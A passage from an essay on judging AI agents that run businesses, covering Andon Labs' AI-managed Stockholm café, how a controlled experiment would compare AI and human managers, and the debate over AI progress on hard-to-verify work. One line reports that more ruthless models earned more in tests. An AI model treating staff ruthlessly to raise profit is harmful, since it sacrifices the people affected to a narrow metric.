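Success is just as hard to interpret as failure. Andon Labs also put an AI agent in charge of a café in Stockholm, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the café's first two weeks. New cafés often attract curious customers, and one run by an AI will attract more of them. According to Fortune (2026), the lead agent also handled the hiring of a barista, from the job advertisement to the offer. That shows it could carry out a whole hiring process, but not that it hired better than a human manager would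 have.

A useful experiment would randomly assign similar shops to be run by an AI system, a person, or a person with an AI adviser. Barak and Edelman's argument is mainly about the difference between the first and third groups. If yearly profits typically vary by $40,000 for reasons the manager can't control, the experiment would need about 250 shops in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a $10,000 advantage.

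Researchers would also have to decide what counts as success. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other founder, welcomes Luna's kindness to its staff but says that more ruthless models made more money in tests. A comparison based only on profit would favour those models.

Single cases are still useful for finding faults. For example, the conversation logs are enough to show that Luna lost track of its policy. But without a comparison group, we can't tell how common such faults are, whether people make fewer of them, or how much profit a better optimiser would add.

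### Work that is hard to check

These results bear on a wider disagreement about where AI is heading. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to close soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for his view was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

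Which view is right depends on how much of the skill models learn from quick feedback, as in mathematics, carries over to work with slow feedback. The battery simulation supports Kapoor and colleagues' view, because the newest models tested there had improved at science questions but got worse at balancing the business. Forecasting and Vending-Bench results fit Patel's view better. The Vending-Bench record has risen by about $820 a month, and forecasting systems have caught up with strong human competitors on questions that often require judgement.

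But forecasts and bank balances are easy to score once the outcome is known, and a simulated year passes quickly. Developers can use such tests to improve their models, whereas a real company gets only one attempt at its next five years. If a board adopted a five-year plan from one of today's models now, it wouldn't know the full result until late 2031, after the date by which Patel expects AI to match the best experts.
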